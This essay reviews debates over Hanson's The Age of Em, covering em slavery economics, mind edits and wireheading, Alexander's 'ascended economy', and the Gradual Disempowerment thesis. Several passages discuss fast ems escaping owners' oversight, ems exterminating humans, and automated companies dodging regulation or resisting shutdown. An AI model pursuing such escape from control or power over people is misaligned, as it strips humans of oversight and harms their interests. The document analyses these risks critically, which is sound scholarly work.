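Peter McCluskey, who wrote the Bayesian Investor review, raised a practical problem for human owners in a comment on Caplan's July post. If an owner checks once a day on an em running at a thousand times human speed, about 2.7 years pass for the em between checks. McCluskey put it at three or four years and compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. An owner who looked away for one minute would miss nearly 17 hours of the em's time. McCluskey expects top managers to do millennia of work between checks, though that would require speeds more than 300 times higher.

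Such managers would be very hard to own. McCluskey thinks a company under close human control would be too static to compete, and ems might found their own companies and grow rich before humans could react. Testing copies would not help much, since a test shows what a worker can do only if later tasks resemble it. Owners could use fast em overseers, but someone would have to watch the overseers too, and McCluskey expects em managers to feel some empathy for em workers.

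Spurs, which would make up most ems at any moment, would be much easier to control. An owner who starts each spur from the same tested file does not have to watch it for years, and can compare its work with that of other copies given the same task. A spur also has little time to plan a revolt. Caplan's forecast is therefore more plausible for spurs than for the long-lived managers above them.

Hanson and Caplan returned to the question of who would be in charge when they debated at the Soho Forum in October 2016. The topic was whether robots will eventually "dominate the world" and end humans' ability to earn wages. According to Caplan (2016), Hanson used "dominate" so loosely that tractors would already count as dominating farming, yet he denied that Mark Zuckerberg dominates Facebook. Caplan also reported that Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation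 at 30 percent. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent.

Caplan thinks that robot-like ems would leave humans in charge and that human-like ems would probably do "terrible things" to humans. If so, humans would have a reason to insist on docile ems even if docility made them less productive. Hanson's dilemma leaves out this motive.

### What an owner gains at subsistence

A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* argues that owning a slave gains almost nothing when free wages are already at subsistence. Suppose an em costs $100 a year to run and a free em earns $100.10. A slave's owner still has to pay the $100, so slavery saves 10 cents a year. If an overseer also costs $100 a year, each overseer has to control 1,000 slaves to break even. Caplan holds that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than free workers do, because slaves cannot threaten to quit. That is plausible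 for a programmer whose salary is many times the cost of food and rent, but taking away this em's power to quit would save its owner only 10 cents a year.

The result depends heavily on the wage. If ems earn 10 percent above subsistence, the owner saves $10 a year on each slave and needs only ten slaves per overseer to break even. If they earn 50 percent above subsistence, two are enough. McCluskey, reviewing the book, thought Hanson was hinting at the 50 percent figure.

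The saving on wages also excludes any extra work that an owner can extract by threat. If fear makes the em produce 5 percent more, the owner gains another $5 a year, fifty times the saving on wages. If fear makes it produce 5 percent less, its work no longer covers its upkeep. The commenter accepts that output would matter more than wages. Owners whose slaves produced 5 percent more could outbid free ems for hardware, since free ems would have only 10 cents to spare. Low wages therefore do not make slavery pointless, because with margins this thin, whichever system is slightly more productive will probably displace the other unless the law prevents it.

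The argument from low wages also implies that a free em would live, materially, much like a slave. The slave gets its upkeep, and the free em gets its upkeep plus 10 cents, enough for less than nine extra hours of running time a year. Unlike the slave, the free em has the right to leave and protection from anyone who would hurt it. Hanson agrees that these matter most, since he regards full control as the main reason to dislike slavery and does not strongly object to milder arrangements that people freely choose. But the right to leave is less useful to an em with almost no savings. Hanson suggests that an em in difficulty could stay free by running more slowly, but 10 cents would buy this em the same few hours of experience at any speed.

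## Alexander: minds edited for work and an economy without people

Scott Alexander is more troubled by what an employer could make an em want than by what an owner could force it to do, which is the subject of Caplan's argument. His friendly review, published on Slate Star Codex on 28 May 2016, recommends *The Age of Em* as "a fantastically fun read" and works largely from Hanson's own economics. But he thinks the competition that drives wages to subsistence would also remove whatever in a worker's mind did not help with the job. He calls the last stage of this process an "ascended economy", which keeps growing after losing its links to human purposes.

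### Contented workers

Alexander starts with Hanson's claim that ems would be content. The em world has low crime, ample food and full employment. "But so does Brave New World", he writes. Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel describes a state that breeds and conditions its citizens to like the work it gives them, and supplies a drug for any remaining unhappiness. Alexander thinks the point of such fiction is that people value more than material security.

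Alexander admits that this is hard to maintain on utilitarian grounds. If ems are really happy working eighteen hours a day, because selection has favoured people who feel that way, their happiness counts, and there is a great deal of it. So he falls back on loyalty to his own values, which he would defend even though they may be "provincial and arbitrary". He also distrusts people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants come to value, since he thinks they are picturing values only slightly more progressive than their own.

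This argument gives people who share Alexander's values a reason to oppose the em world, but it gives Hanson no reason to change his mind. A farmer in 1500 could have made the same argument against our society, and Alexander agrees that our ancestors would find it horrifying. The rest of Alexander's case is harder for Hanson to dismiss, because it concerns changes that could remove things both men value.

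### Mind tweaks

A mind tweak is a small edit to an em's emulated brain, comparable in effect to a psychiatric drug. Hanson thinks brains are too complex for anyone to redesign in the em era, but he expects about a thousand useful tweaks. Alexander compares this to someone who can't write a web page but can work out how to change its background colour.

He expects tweaks to be far more powerful than drugs. A pill affects the whole brain and the rest of the body, whereas a tweak could change one small region of a mind that has no body. Researchers could also run randomised trials on thousands of copies of the same em, and use a saved file to restore any that died.

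Hanson suggests that ems might suppress their sexuality, since sex takes time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. Alexander notes that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already does this, and he expects ems to adopt the tweak "about ten minutes after" their era begins. Hanson expects a milder change. He assumes that ems will keep fairly strong desires for sex and partners, and notes that even eunuchs often wanted to marry.

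Stimulants such as Adderall and modafinil would be more useful to an employer. Their main drawbacks today are addiction and damage to health, and neither matters much if the worker has no body and a backup copy is always available. Alexander therefore thinks an employer would have no reason not to keep every em permanently on a better version of Adderall. He mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and starts to wonder about philosophy. In Alexander's scenario, the employer would not need to delete this em, because a higher dose would stop the wondering.

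Alexander's worst case is wireheading, which means stimulating a mind's reward centre directly, so that pleasure no longer depends on anything the mind does or gets. This takes brain surgery in a human but would take only a line of code in an em. An em that could stimulate itself could feel wonderful at any time, and Alexander says questions about leisure would then become irrelevant. But an em that did this all day would earn nothing and soon be unable to pay for its hardware. Competition would favour ems whose pleasure depended on their output, and employers would be the obvious people to arrange that.

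Alexander thinks slavery "isn't nearly as abject and inferior a condition" as having someone else hold this switch. A slave can at least hate the work. Hanson's reasons for expecting little slavery do not resolve this problem, because an employer could pay a wage, respect the em's legal right to leave, and still make sure it never wanted to.

Like the hypnotised student in Bales's paper, such an em would be willing because someone else had made it so, and its contentment would therefore be no evidence that its terms were fair. Hanson could reply that some ems would freely agree to hand over the switch. Perhaps they would, and selection for willingness would then make them more common. But an em that agreed could hardly reconsider afterwards, because its employer would control how it felt about the bargain.

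An employer who combines the switch with the stimulants gets a worker who neither has nor wants any thoughts except about the task. Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world of such ems and an economy with no people in it. He is not even sure what it would mean for them to be conscious, because "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". This reasoning is too hasty, because a mind that thinks only about invoices might still be bored, frightened or delighted, and the difference between those feelings matters a good deal.

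### All work and no fun

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a similar future twelve years earlier in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), calling it "All-Work-And-No-Fun". Humans enjoy jokes, love, games, art and friendship because these inclinations helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not help uploads compete. The fittest upload might do nothing but repetitive drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

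Bostrom doubted that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can grow. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need to do because they would reproduce by copying. An auditor could also inspect an upload's abilities directly, much as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches.

In a 2014 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander drew on Bostrom's work and said he tended to think Hanson was crazy on this subject. He argued that fierce competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, must eliminate love, family, art and hobbies. In such an economy, he wrote, any agent with a disadvantage not offset by an advantage "has already lost".

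Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, asked how these workers would feel. He argued that one cannot infer an em's mood from its working conditions, because digital drugs or surgery could easily adjust the mood. The owners of capital would choose whichever mood got the most work done. The em economy could be "quite paradisiacal" if that mood is "joyful eagerness", but it could be worse than any poverty in history if the mood is an anxious fixation on not making mistakes.

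Bostrom does not claim to know which. In surveys, most people say they are fairly happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved because it made people more popular. Employers might have no use for cheerfulness. His uncertainty weakens Hanson's argument that em lives would be good because productive people tend to be happier, since that finding comes from unedited minds. It also weakens Alexander's assumption that employers would control their workers through pleasure.

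### Hanson's defence of work and breaks

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accused Alexander of seeing value only in leisure, sex and stray thoughts, and found this ironic because Alexander held a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and wrote long, careful essays on the side. Hanson added that most of the people we admire are workaholics, so we should be able to admire workaholic ems.

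That is a fair reply to the parts of the review that treat lost leisure as lost humanity, but it does not address the worry about the switch. Alexander presumably writes his essays because the subjects interest him. The em he describes would have no interests and would work just as eagerly on anything its employer chose.

Hanson's second reply is that human habits of mind exist because they once helped our ancestors compete, so he expects ems to repair and reuse them instead of throwing them out. Workers who take breaks get more done, and people whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who focus only on the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help maintain.

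According to *The Age of Em*, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute, and rest restores about 1 percent a minute. An em that works for an hour therefore loses 6 percent and needs six minutes of rest to recover it. Six minutes in every 66 is 9 percent, roughly the one-tenth of the workday that Hanson sets aside for breaks. In a twelve-hour day, these breaks total about 65 minutes.

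But these figures give employers a reason to allow breaks only for ems that carry on working. Suppose an employer copies a rested em every hour and ends each copy before it needs a break. A copy's performance falls from 100 to 94 percent over the hour, an average of 97 percent. An em that takes breaks also averages 97 percent while it works, but it works for only 60 of every 66 minutes. The short-lived copies therefore get 10 percent more done on the same hardware, a gain equal to the whole margin above subsistence that Hanson seems to think typical.

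Hanson uses the fatigue figures to predict that many spurs will last about an hour. In Alexander's more extreme example, a surgeon gets one good night's sleep, and the hospital then makes a fresh copy for every shift. Spurs miss the chance to learn from their work, so jobs that depend on experience would still need ems who rest. But most ems at any moment would be spurs, and giving them breaks would only reduce the time they work.

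A tweak could also reduce how much rest ems need. If a stimulant halved the rate of fatigue, an em would need three minutes' rest for each hour of work instead of six, and breaks would fall from 9 percent of its day to under 5. By Hanson's argument, ems would keep breaks, daydreams and love as long as these were profitable, but anyone who found a cheaper substitute would have a strong incentive to sell it.

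A reader commenting on Hanson's post explained how quickly such a substitute could spread. Suppose researchers edit an em to do the same work with 10 percent less computing, and charge 5 percent of its wages for the licence. If an ordinary em costs $100 a year to run, the edited one costs $90. The edited em can accept a wage of $96, pay the researchers $4.80 and have $1.20 left after running costs, while an ordinary em cannot live on $96. Copies of one edited em could take over the industry, and the researchers would collect nearly 5 percent of its wage bill until someone made a better one. Many people would look for edits because the potential income is so large.

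Hanson's best answer is that there may not be many such edits to find. The parts of a brain depend on one another, so an edit that stopped an em from daydreaming might also make it worse at spotting mistakes. He therefore thinks ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, and more likely to have weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting. That concedes a good deal to Alexander, who is worried about what ems would want. An em that could love a painting but never feels like looking at one has already undergone part of the change he fears.

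Hanson also said he was offering no "long term assurances" and was defending only his picture of the early em era. That era may be short, because researchers running at a thousand times human speed would do about 83 years of work in the first month.

### An economy without people

Many readers of the review doubted that an economy could lose its human purposes altogether, so Alexander expanded on the idea two days later in *Ascended Economy?*, also on Slate Star Codex. He credits the philosopher Nick Land as his inspiration, though Land does not see the outcome as a dystopia. Alexander asks readers to imagine a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders want a comfortable retirement. The batteries let a mother drive her child to football practice.

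The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm that evolves better designs, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits. Next, an automated investment fund buys out the shareholders, and the company starts selling its batteries to trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. By then, no person involved has a reason to want a battery. If every company did the same, the result would be a "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless" economy that could go on opening mines, building factories and perhaps colonising space.

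The smallest version of an economy without people needs only two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they can trade and expand indefinitely without anyone else wanting steel or robots.

Alexander then argues against himself. The first companies had to sell to humans, who were the only customers. Later companies sold to those companies, so every supply chain should end in something a person wants. Ownership works the same way, since an investment fund needs investors and eventually some of them have to be people. A rich eccentric could set up the steel and robot loop on purpose, but Alexander sees no reason anyone would.

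An economy without people could still arise by accident. Two pricing algorithms once raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million without anyone intending it. Alexander also suggests that purposes could drift along a long chain of companies. If every company served the one before it with 99 percent accuracy, and the errors compounded, only about 37 percent of the original purpose would remain after a hundred links. Real companies have customers who complain, which should correct some of this drift, but the customers in the middle of the chain would be algorithms too.

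The counter-argument therefore suggests that a completely pointless economy is unlikely, at least at first, but it doesn't show that the human owners would be in control. Alexander thinks citizens with shares in such an economy might do extremely well for a while. But companies already look for loopholes in laws that reduce their profits, and an automated company would have no ethical constraints except those its programmers had managed to build in. Regulating companies would then become the problem of aligning AI, which means getting a very capable system to pursue what people want.

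Some of these companies might also be impossible to shut down. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing app that takes payment in Bitcoin and uses part of each fare to pay anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but it would have to arrest every driver and passenger to stop the service. A more capable company ordered to maximise shareholder value might destroy a continent for profit, even if many of its shareholders lived there.

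In this post, Alexander keeps Hanson's assumptions of fast growth and no sudden leap in AI, but deliberately drops ems and the idea that humanlike minds are an important part of the workforce. He warns that people could lose control of the economy and that it could stop serving any purpose of theirs. That is a serious objection to full automation but not a charge of exploitation, because machines that feel nothing do the work.

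Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this part of the argument and cite both Alexander's post and Hanson's book. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that this reason disappears once AI can replace them. Owning shares might not be enough to protect people. They could stay rich while their share of the economy shrank and most activity came to serve goals irrelevant to them, or AI firms could outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, whereas people who saw it happening would organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but expect the growing economic power of automated companies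 to weaken it.

Alexander is surprisingly relaxed about the morality of an ascended economy. At the end of his review of Hanson's book, he says that with some effort one could write it off as "morally neutral", because everyone in it would be either unconscious or permanently wireheaded. Biological humans might live alongside it in something like Amish communities, supported by their investments. He considers this slightly worse than a future with well-aligned AI but "much better than we have any right to expect".

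Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between heavily edited ems and an ascended economy, which he considers morally neutral. The edited ems should then be neutral too, yet he ranks their condition below slavery. The difference is whether their bliss is permanent. Ems in constant bliss might have nothing to complain of, at least if only their feelings matter. But an employer can use pleasure as an incentive only if the employer can turn it off, so the ems Alexander fears would spend part of their lives without it, working to get it back.
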